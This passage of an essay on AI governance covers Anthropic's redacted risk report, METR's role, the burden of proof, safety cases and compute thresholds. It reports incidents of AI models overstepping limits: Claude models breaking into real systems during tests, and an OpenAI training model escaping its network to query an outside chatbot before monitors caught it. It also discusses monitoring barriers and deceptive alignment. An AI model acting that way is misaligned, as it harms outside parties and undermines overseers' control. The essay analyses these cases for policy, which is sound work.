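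Even a single sentence can change between the private and public versions of a report. Anthropic's public report in August put the gain in research speed from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the unpublished text as less certain. That text gave a central estimate just under two, which it described as more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

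The public sentence was defensible, since the company's best estimate was below two. But it made a close result sound reassuring, and only someone with both versions could notice. A separate study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

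### Two readings of the same break-ins

People who have the same evidence can still disagree about what it means. The four break-ins by Claude models all happened in tests that one outside partner had built for Anthropic. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet available. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that this mistake explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later backed away from the letter, and that Amodei accepted the company could have handled it better.

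The letter's reading has some merit. A model that attacks a target because its instructions describe the target as simulated is not obviously pursuing its own goals, and four cases among hundreds of millions of transcripts are not many. But the faulty set-up explains only how Claude could reach real systems. The question of whether Claude should have realised they were real and stopped is about the model, not the set-up.

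Anthropic's own risk report was more cautious than the letter. It raised the company's rating of misalignment risk, citing the recent incidents, but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The Next Web takes this to mean that the rating rose because of uncertainty, not new evidence. However, an incident that makes a company less sure of its argument is also evidence, even if nobody can yet say how much it should count.

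Britain's AI Security Institute reported a further incident in August 2026, from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic's September assessment of the four break-ins did not cover it, but the company said it planned to examine those transcripts too. A government body had therefore given its account before the developer had done its analysis. The asbestos researcher Irving Selikoff had a similar advantage because he used a union's membership rolls and did not depend on a manufacturer's records. The institute is less independent than Selikoff was, because it usually needs a developer to supply the model before it can test anything.

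### Information that a law can compel

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission compel model providers to supply information. A formal request must explain what the Commission wants and why, and set a deadline. If the documents are insufficient, the Commission may evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access to the model through a software interface or to its source code. It can also fine a provider that refuses access or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

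These powers have limits besides the dispute over whether the Act covers research before release. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may never see what the Commission obtains. Officials also need people who can interpret the evidence. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with Britain's institute, so regulators partly depend on the same specialists whom the companies invite in. This is understandable in such a young field, but a regulator's reading of the evidence may be less independent of METR's than it looks.

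California's SB 53 requires less of developers. Besides reporting incidents, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must also state how far outside evaluators took part, though it does not have to hire any. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. But the developer writes all the summaries, and the law gives the office no right to inspect a model or read the transcripts on which the summaries are based.

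SB 53 also lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can, and keep the full text for five years. During that time a court could still obtain it, much as American plaintiffs obtained Sumner Simpson's letters about asbestos. But those letters came out more than forty years after he wrote them, so five years may be too short if an AI harm takes long to appear.

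Congress can compel more disclosure than California can. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see METR's full report. A committee could read the missing pages in confidence, so Anthropic's concern about competitors would be a reason to handle them carefully but not to withhold them.

The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic noted when it announced METR's new access. The pledge could improve on current practice, especially at companies that have let outsiders see little. The size of the improvement will depend on what the auditors may read and publish, and on whether a company can dismiss an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

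### Secrecy and the invited evaluator

Anthropic has a better case for secrecy than the asbestos manufacturers had. It argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. The commercial reason for withholding information about acceleration is also partly a safety reason. If rapid progress is itself dangerous, publishing how one company achieved it could add to the danger by making every other company faster.

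Sharing secrets with outside evaluators also increases the risk of theft, because each organisation that holds them is another target. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public infrastructure for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

The company decides when this case applies, which is a problem. Data on how fast a developer is improving its models would interest a competitor, but the public also needs them to judge the danger. The developer therefore has an obvious interest in stressing their value to competitors, and outsiders can't tell from a redacted document whether the cuts were justified. In October 2025, METR could at least read the missing passages and vouch for the cuts. In November 2026, it could report that important evidence was missing and describe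 some of it. This is progress since 1951, when readers of the Saranac laboratory's report on asbestos had no idea that anyone had removed the findings on tumours.

It is less clear how independent METR can be. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

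Money is a smaller problem than one might expect. METR is funded by donations and had recently raised commitments of around $71 million over six months. For the acceleration study, it accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. With that much money of its own, METR can risk annoying a developer, and the reviews it published in October and November, after Gyges wrote, suggest that it is willing to do so.

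However, METR depends on access that Anthropic can end. It is worth listening to largely because it has seen things nobody else outside the company has seen. Amodei's comparison with banks fails here, because a bank's supervisors have a legal right to be there and the bank cannot remove them after a critical report. Anthropic's power to end access matters even if METR is neither timid nor biased, because a developer that can choose its evaluators can choose one that is timid or biased.

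So Gyges is right about authority but too dismissive of what an invited evaluator can achieve. METR's work has brought to light an incident that Anthropic's own search had missed, and has put serious criticism of the company's evidence on the public record. But METR cannot require Anthropic to keep it on as an evaluator, or to let it publish the evidence that convinced it. A body with legal powers and a duty of confidentiality could at least read that evidence in full without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors. The Commission comes closest to this, provided the material bears on the company's duties under the AI Act, whereas California's emergency office receives a summary.

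## How much proof is required and who must supply it

A regulator may obtain every document a company holds and still not know whether the company's product is dangerous. Two rules then determine what happens. The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts on it. The burden of proof determines who must supply that evidence, and whoever bears this burden loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

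"We need more proof" can refer to how much proof is required or to who must supply it, which causes a good deal of confusion. Courts treat the two separately. A prosecutor and a person suing a neighbour both bear the burden of proof, but the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the person suing need only show that the claim is more likely true than false. For new medicines, the seller bears the burden, so a drug with doubtful safety data stays off the market even if nobody has shown that it hurt a patient.

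### Beck's case against strict proof

In *Risk Society*, Beck illustrated his argument about the standard of proof with West German parents whose children had attacks of pseudo-croup, a hacking cough that leaves a child struggling to breathe at night. The parents blamed air pollution and formed more than 100 local groups. Scientists called the connection unproven, and Beck observed that the parents' experience was worth nothing as long as it conflicted with the scientific view.

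Beck granted that high standards of proof are generally praiseworthy in science. But when scientists raise the standard for hazards, they shrink "the circle of recognized risks" that justify action, and the hazards outside it keep growing because nobody acts on them. He called the result "a covert coalition" between strict scientific practice and threats to life.

He also pointed out that an error has different consequences for the scientist who makes it and the people exposed to the risk. A scientist who gets a risk wrong suffers a blemish on his reputation at worst, and may even be promoted if the mistake suits influential people. The same mistake can give someone exposed to the substance liver damage or cancer.

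This is a good argument against treating scientific caution as neutral, but it does not by itself justify a low standard, because a stricter standard also keeps out false alarms. Beck partly saw this when he wrote that relaxing the proof of causation would be like a dam bursting, with a flood of newly recognised risks that would shake the whole social and political order. He meant to explain why the authorities resist, but some of the things newly counted as risks would be harmless.

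False alarms can also injure people. In 1976 the US government feared an influenza pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million Americans. The pandemic never came, and several hundred of the people vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis.

Regulatory false alarms may be rare. In 2013 Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms, and considered only four of them to be so. However, researchers have little reason to keep studying a product after a government bans it, so false alarms are harder to discover than missed hazards. The harm they cause is also harder to trace, because nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited from a drug that no company developed, whereas a sick worker has medical records.

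### When it makes sense to act

Suppose that restricting a harmless product costs F and permitting a dangerous one costs M. Let p be the probability that the product is dangerous, and assume for simplicity that a correct decision costs nothing. Permitting the product then has an expected loss of pM, and restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − p)F. Restriction is the better choice when

p > F/(F + M).

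If a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a missed hazard a loss of 9, a regulator minimises expected losses by acting once the probability of danger reaches 10 per cent. Waiting until it reaches 95 per cent would minimise them only if the loss from a false alarm were nineteen times the loss from a missed hazard.

Researchers conventionally call a result significant when data at least that extreme would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no effect. A significant result therefore does not mean that the hazard is 95 per cent probable. But a regulator who waits for one is asking for fairly strong evidence, which a small study of a real hazard will often fail to provide.

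The formula also clarifies Beck's point about who bears the losses. Suppose a scientist loses 9 by announcing a hazard that turns out not to exist and 1 by overlooking a real one, while a parent loses 1 from the false alarm and 9 from the missed hazard. The scientist should speak up when the probability that the hazard is real reaches 0.9 and the parent when it reaches 0.1, so they can disagree about what to do even if they agree completely about the evidence.

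The burden of proof matters most between the extremes. The table compares two rules that both use a 95 per cent standard. The last column gives the choice with the lower expected loss when F is 1 and M is 9.

| Probability of danger | "Restrict only if harm is 95% proven" | "Sell only if safety is 95% proven" | Lower expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | On sale | On sale | Permit (0.27 against 0.97) |
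| 0.07 | On sale | Blocked | Permit (0.63 against 0.93) |
| 0.30 | On sale | Blocked | Restrict (0.70 against 2.70) |
| 0.97 | Blocked | Blocked | Restrict (0.03 against 8.73) |

At a probability of 0.3, neither side can prove its case, so the first rule permits the product and the second blocks it, even though the evidence and the standard of proof are the same. With these costs, the first rule leads to the wrong decision at every probability between 0.1 and 0.95. The second is wrong only between 0.05 and 0.1, where it blocks products worth permitting. If false alarms were the more costly error, the second rule would do worse.

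The burden of proof also affects who has a reason to find out more. In the example with a probability of 0.3, a test that settled the question would be worth up to 0.7, the loss that remains under the better choice. Under the first rule, the company has little reason to pay for such a test, because it can keep selling its product while the doubt remains. Under the second, it has a reason to pay, because it cannot sell the product until it has removed the doubt.

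All this assumes that someone can estimate p and M, which is doubtful for the most serious AI risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI because there are no past data to check the estimates against. A huge M is also a problem. If a missed hazard is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about one in a million, and almost any imaginable catastrophe will pass it. Restrictions may also create dangers, for instance by helping a less careful competitor.

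The formula is not enough to decide whether to restrict AI because of the risk of extinction. But it shows that "wait until it is proven" depends on an assumption about what would be lost by acting or by waiting, and people who say it should be willing to defend that assumption.

### What a clean record proves

A company that has to prove that a technology is safe will usually point to an absence of accidents. The strength of this evidence depends on how many chances there were for an accident.

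Let q be the true probability of failure in one trial. The probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this expression equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record at 95 per cent confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n this rate is roughly 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore show that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. About three million trials without a failure are needed to show that it is below one in a million.

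Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that this record made engineers complacent enough to neglect warnings. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent. Even the whole shuttle fleet's 24 successful missions by then could not rule out a rate of 11 per cent.

The calculation also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble actual use. A developer who runs three million slight variations of one prompt has far fewer than three million independent trials. A model that recognises tests may also fail more often outside them, and running more tests would not reveal this.

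### Benzene, TSCA and REACH

American and European chemical laws have assigned the burden of proof differently. The US Supreme Court considered who should bear it in a 1980 case about benzene, a solvent and petrol ingredient that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air to a tenth of its previous level because it knew of no safe level. The oil industry sued and won. According to the leading opinion, the agency first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the old limit.

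Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions. He thought a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a glass of chlorinated water clearly insignificant, but said that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from breathing petrol vapour. The dissenting judges objected that the burden of proof would leave workers to bear the consequences of the uncertainty when medicine could not yet measure the risk.

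The agency did the analysis and adopted the same stricter limit again in 1987. Asking for numbers was reasonable, but William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan later estimated that workers' exposure to benzene above that limit during the nine years of delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia.

The original Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 put a much heavier burden of proof on the regulator. Companies could keep selling any of the roughly 62,000 existing chemicals unless the Environmental Protection Agency showed that it posed an unreasonable risk. The agency could order a company to test a chemical, but generally had to show first that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it. In nearly three decades, the agency required tests of fewer than 200 of these chemicals.

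The law also required the agency to choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the agency banned most products containing asbestos. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not properly considered milder measures. By then, asbestos was one of the best-documented industrial hazards. Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

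The European Union moved much of the burden of proof to companies with its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007 and follows the principle "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance each year must register it and supply information about its hazards. The company must supply more information as the tonnage rises.

REACH does not generally require companies to prove that their chemicals are safe, though. Registration isn't approval, and the authorities usually still have to show an unacceptable risk before they restrict a substance. Companies need permission only for a list of especially worrying chemicals, and they have to justify their requests. Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade the decision maker, and REACH mostly shifts the first. This is a smaller change than the slogan suggests, but it removes the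 trap in TSCA.

### The argument over "evidence-based" AI policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He wrote that the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models.

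Casper and colleagues quote several people who wanted proof before new regulation, including Martin Casado and Jacob Helberg. Casado, a technology investor, argued that governments should not depart from existing rules until they understand the marginal risk, meaning how much danger AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Helberg, then advising on technology at a Stanford centre, said there had been no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. A high standard of proof can therefore count against ethics researchers as well as safety researchers, even though ethics researchers have documented harms such as a hospital program that underrated the needs of Black patients.

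The most careful version came from Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, who wrote in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the policy. The case for it is that a bad rule may do damage for years, and legislators who act on guesses may regulate the wrong thing.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing Chat sent users threatening messages in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to produce hateful statements about a group, but the model may keep subtler associations that simple tests miss. Much of the evidence also comes from researchers with ties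 to the industry. Five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had affiliations with companies, including Meta, that the article did not name.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also asks readers to guess which of several quotations came from the AI debate and which from people who opposed action on tobacco and climate change. They are hard to tell apart, but this proves little, because the same demand for evidence can be reasonable when the evidence is lacking and unreasonable when it already exists. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. His demand was unreasonable because the US Surgeon General had reported a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer.

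Their better argument rests on the difference between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding the release of certain models, while process rules limit how they do it, for example by making them assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one by setting up a government institute. California has since adopted several through SB 53.

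They add that a company without such duties may be better off not writing its worries down. Lawyers warn engineers that an email about a possible defect can be shown to a jury. Whoever must prove harm then lacks the best evidence, because the company has deliberately avoided creating it.

Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the downside of process rules "practically negligible". Suppose a reporting duty costs 0.01, whether or not the hazard is real, and prevents 5 per cent of a possible loss of 9. The duty is worth adopting if the probability of the hazard exceeds about 2 per cent. But if nobody reads the reports and they prevent only a thousandth of the loss, the duty is not worth adopting even if the hazard is certain. So a law that requires reports should also provide regulators with people who can use them.

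The two sides have since moved closer. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, argues that policy must also help generate evidence, and that disagreement among experts should prompt policymakers to speed up that work. Beckwith (2025) reports in *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy* that the group also admits that people working on different areas of AI policy disagree about what counts as credible evidence. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues still differ from Casper and colleagues in emphasis, but both groups reject the idea that governments should wait for researchers to finish.

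### Evidence that arrives late

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) worked with more than 100 other experts to synthesise the evidence on general-purpose AI in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated an adviser, but the writers had full control of the content. The report aims to help policymakers with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". In a passage quoted by barnoldlaw (2026), it explains that AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable while evidence on their risks is slow to emerge. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises that waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible, but acting on too little has its own risks.

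The report leaves policymakers to decide under uncertainty and does not assign the burden of proof to either developers or their critics. If policymakers do nothing, the burden falls by default on whoever wants a restriction.

The problem is worse for AI than it was for chemicals because AI models change so quickly. Benzene was the same substance in 1987 as in 1978, so research done over those nine years still applied to it. A study of an AI model may appear after its developer has replaced the model twice. Researchers can still learn things that apply to later models, but they have to argue that the results carry over, and a sceptic can always reply that the new model is different.

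Governments facing this dilemma can also take a cheap or temporary measure while they collect evidence, and withdraw it if the danger turns out to be small. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited "preliminary evidence" that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. This evidence and the July attack on Hugging Face led the company to strengthen its safeguards, and it had halted some of the model's training for two weeks. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold. Acting on weak evidence made sense because a false alarm would have meant only some delay and expense for the company.

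### Consensus before superintelligence

A statement from October 2025 puts the burden of proof on developers. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* explains that the organisers wanted to publicise how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build such systems.

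Opponents of regulation also often demand a scientific consensus that a product is dangerous before a government restricts it. Under the statement, scientists would have to agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone could build it. Disagreement among scientists about AI would block regulation under the opponents' standard and development under the statement's.

Scientists disagree a great deal. Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence-based approach to AI policy*, a summary of Bommasani and colleagues' article, describes "striking divides" in the AI community and predicts that consensus will be difficult. The ban could therefore last a very long time. Its supporters would answer that this is appropriate if scientists cannot agree whether a technology will kill everyone. The formula supports them if M is large enough and a worldwide ban is feasible.

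The statement's main weakness is that it doesn't specify which scientists count, how broad their agreement must be, or what evidence should persuade them. If the standard is read loosely, developers could assemble a friendly majority, but a strict reading could let a few holdouts keep the ban in place forever. This vagueness may be acceptable in a short public statement, but a law would have to be more specific.

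### OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that such arguments are common in nuclear power and aviation, and proposes that AI developers use them for decisions such as whether to release a model. A company sets out general policy in its safety framework, but in a safety case it has to justify the safety of a specific system.

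The burden of proof is on the developer, who must make a claim, divide it into smaller claims and provide evidence for each. For example, the main claim might be that a model in training will not attack anyone outside the company. The developer could argue that the model cannot leave its test environment, that monitors would detect it if it did, and that staff could then stop it in time. A critic who doubts the conclusion can look for the weakest of these claims.

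*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies methods from older industries to two AI hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Many existing risk reports would not meet those industries' standards. METR, for instance, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low but did not agree that the company's report could confidently rule out misalignment.

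OpenAI accepted much of the principle in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to assess than aircraft or reactors.

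OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and if the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or drop a release. It seems willing to do so, since in late September Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that it had dropped one.

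An incident that month shows how a safety case can help. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI's new control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is an improvement, but it would not have made anyone give the order sooner. A reviewer with a proper safety case would ask for evidence of how long people need to decide.

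The company still decides whether its own evidence of safety is sufficient. An internal safety group may check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In Britain, by contrast, an offshore oil operator must submit a safety case to a regulator and cannot run a platform until the regulator accepts it. Britain introduced this requirement after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 men.

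An outside reader doesn't guarantee a good safety case either. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger. The official review found that the people who prepared and checked it had treated it as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that AI companies' statements about loss of control are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, wants outside investigators to form and test hypotheses, as scientists do, rather than only audit what a company has written. Cotra also wants them to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other researchers can judge the investigators. This would reduce companies' advantage in choosing which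 claims to defend, though investigators would still need the companies to give them access.

On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed common rules for all developers. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each new threshold of capability, and that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal places the burden of proof on developers but does not specify where the first threshold lies or what evidence would pass the check.

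### Can anyone prove a negative?

Regulators ask for enough evidence, not for certainty. Nobody can prove with certainty even that asbestos causes cancer. Developers can object that all such rules ask for the impossible, since nobody can prove that a model will never do something terrible, but the rules don't require that proof. Drug companies have had to provide evidence of safety for decades, and they sell thousands of medicines that nobody has proved harmless.

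The objection has more force when the failure must be extremely rare. No developer can run three million realistic trials of an AI takeover. Engineers deal with this by testing barriers separately. If a harmful act must get past two barriers, and each fails at most once in a thousand attempts, both will fail together about once in a million. Showing this takes about 3,000 trials of each barrier without a failure, or 6,000 in all.

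The reduction depends on the barriers failing independently, which is hard to show for AI. A capable model may work on two barriers at once, and whatever helps it past one could help it past the other. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two layers that it describes as independent. A safety case would have to justify that description, preferably with tests in which strong models try to defeat both layers together.

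For some systems, no available evidence will be good enough, so a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer amounts to a ban, and its supporters should say so openly. People who want restrictions face the same difficulty. Nobody can prove that a future model will cause a catastrophe before it does, so a rule that demands such proof in effect permits the model.

Legislators can make either rule fairer by stating in advance which tests a developer must run, how many failures it may have, and who will judge the results. The developer and its critics could then know what it has to show and what would count against it. But someone has to decide how low the failure rate must be before anyone can design those tests.

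## Who sets the acceptable level of risk

Governments usually set limits on how much of a chemical people may eat or breathe. In the second chapter of *Risk Society*, Beck called these limits a "phony trick". AI laws and company policies now contain limits too. Most of them concern a model's size or abilities rather than the harm it may do, and the company that builds the model often writes the limit.

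### What a limit permits

Beck's example was a West German decree that set maximum amounts of pesticides in food and tobacco. He complained that such a decree also permits pesticides up to the maximum, and he called limits "blank checks" for poisoning people a bit. If a lettuce carries slightly less pesticide than the maximum, then legally the grower has poisoned nobody, even if the residue harms the person who eats it.

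He thought the substances missing from the decree were more dangerous than those in it. The decree omitted whole families of toxins because the law did not class them as pesticides, so producers could use them freely. Officials typically took three or four years to assess a new compound, if they noticed it at all, and producers could use it in the meantime.

Beck also doubted that the experts knew enough to set the limits. Toxicologists commonly take the highest dose that does a laboratory animal no visible harm and divide it by 100, allowing a factor of ten for differences between species and another ten for differences among people. TCDD, the dioxin that escaped from a factory at Seveso in Italy in 1976, is three to five thousand times as toxic to guinea pigs as to hamsters. If toxicologists had tested it only on hamsters, a factor of ten would not have protected guinea pigs, and they did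 not know which of the two animals people resembled.

The real test starts when people eat the food, but Beck complained that nobody systematically records the results. Anyone who falls ill has to prove the cause, and officials can reply that the producer kept to the limit. Parents of coughing children faced the same problem when they challenged air pollution limits.

### Ten lawful doses

Beck compared the system to a gang of poisoners who stand before their victim and assure the judge that each of them stayed well under the limit. Suppose a meal contains ten substances, each at 20 per cent of its own limit. If their effects add, the combined exposure is the sum of each dose divided by its limit:

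10 × 0.2 = 2.

The diner has taken in twice the acceptable amount, although every dose was lawful.

The assumption that effects add is roughly right for chemicals that harm the body in the same way, such as the many insecticides that block the same enzyme. Chemicals that act in unrelated ways may have no combined effect at such doses, while some combinations do more harm than adding their effects would predict. A toxicologist could also reply that twice the limit is still only a fiftieth of the dose that left the animals unharmed. But the factor of 100 was meant to cover ignorance about differences between species and individuals, and the combination of chemicals in this meal reduces that margin to 50.

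The usual defence of limits is that authorities cannot enforce anything without them. An inspector who finds pesticide on a lettuce needs a numerical limit to justify seizing it. Without one, the grower can say the amount is harmless, and the inspector has to prove otherwise at every farm.

Beck preferred the premise that people should not poison one another at all, which he called "not totally absurd". The US Congress came close to this in 1958, when it prohibited food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Chemists then built instruments that could detect smaller traces, so the rule became stricter without anyone deciding that it should. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from this rule and required a "reasonable certainty of no harm" instead. The same law required regulators to consider the combined effects of pesticides that act in the same way,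 which partly addresses the problem of the ten doses.

Defenders of pesticide limits are right that a society using pesticides needs such limits, and Beck granted that they may prevent the worst. His criticism of what people conclude from the limits is more convincing. A grower who meets the limit has obeyed a rule, but that doesn't show the lettuce is harmless.

### From Seoul to the Code of Practice

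At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Governments hosted the summit and publicised the promise, but each company would choose its own thresholds, with input from others, including its home government "as appropriate".

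Most of the companies wrote capability thresholds into their safety frameworks. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a science graduate make a biological weapon, and the framework specifies the safeguards the company will need once a model can do it. A company can test for an ability, at least in principle. The probability of an attack is much harder to estimate because it also depends on how many people want to commit one and how good the police are, so few frameworks include a probability of harm.

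A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models must define tiers for each systemic risk, mainly in terms of a model's capabilities, and justify how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its assessment, much as toxicologists do. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it or else withhold or withdraw the model. The company sets the tiers itself, but the Commission's AI Office can question them.

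California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to recognise catastrophic capabilities, but it does not specify what those thresholds should be. The state mostly requires developers to set their own limits for dangerous AI capabilities, whereas it set the limit for pesticides on lettuce itself.

### Counting operations

Legislators have themselves set one kind of AI threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's requirements for models with systemic risk cover those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). SB 53 uses 10²⁶, ten times as many.

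These numbers determine which models get official attention. They are not acceptable levels in Beck's sense, since neither law forbids larger models or declares smaller ones safe. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls such thresholds one of the best options currently available for identifying potentially high-risk models and triggering further scrutiny. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet, and a small company can easily tell that the rules do not apply to it.

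But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned that some models trained with little computing power could pose significant risks, and that better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 10²⁵ two years later.

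Early forecasts pointed to a different problem, that the thresholds would catch more and more models. In April 2025 Kumar and Manning estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Around the same time, Willison (2025) reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but future models would be much bigger.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the models the company released in 2026 were also below 10²⁶, including some that had advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that people often overestimate how much computing power the company uses, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026),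 backslashN writes that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training, and calls the news bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power.

The European and Californian laws treat such models differently:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| What counts | Work meant to improve the model before release, including generating synthetic training data | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes |
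| Models below the threshold | The Commission can designate them, for example because of their capabilities or number of users | No official can designate them |
| Changing the threshold | The Commission can amend it | The legislature must amend it, with yearly advice from a state department |

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ but below the Californian threshold of 10²⁶. The EU presumes that it has the high-impact capabilities that define systemic risk, though its developer may argue otherwise. A Claude model would avoid this presumption only if it were trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk.

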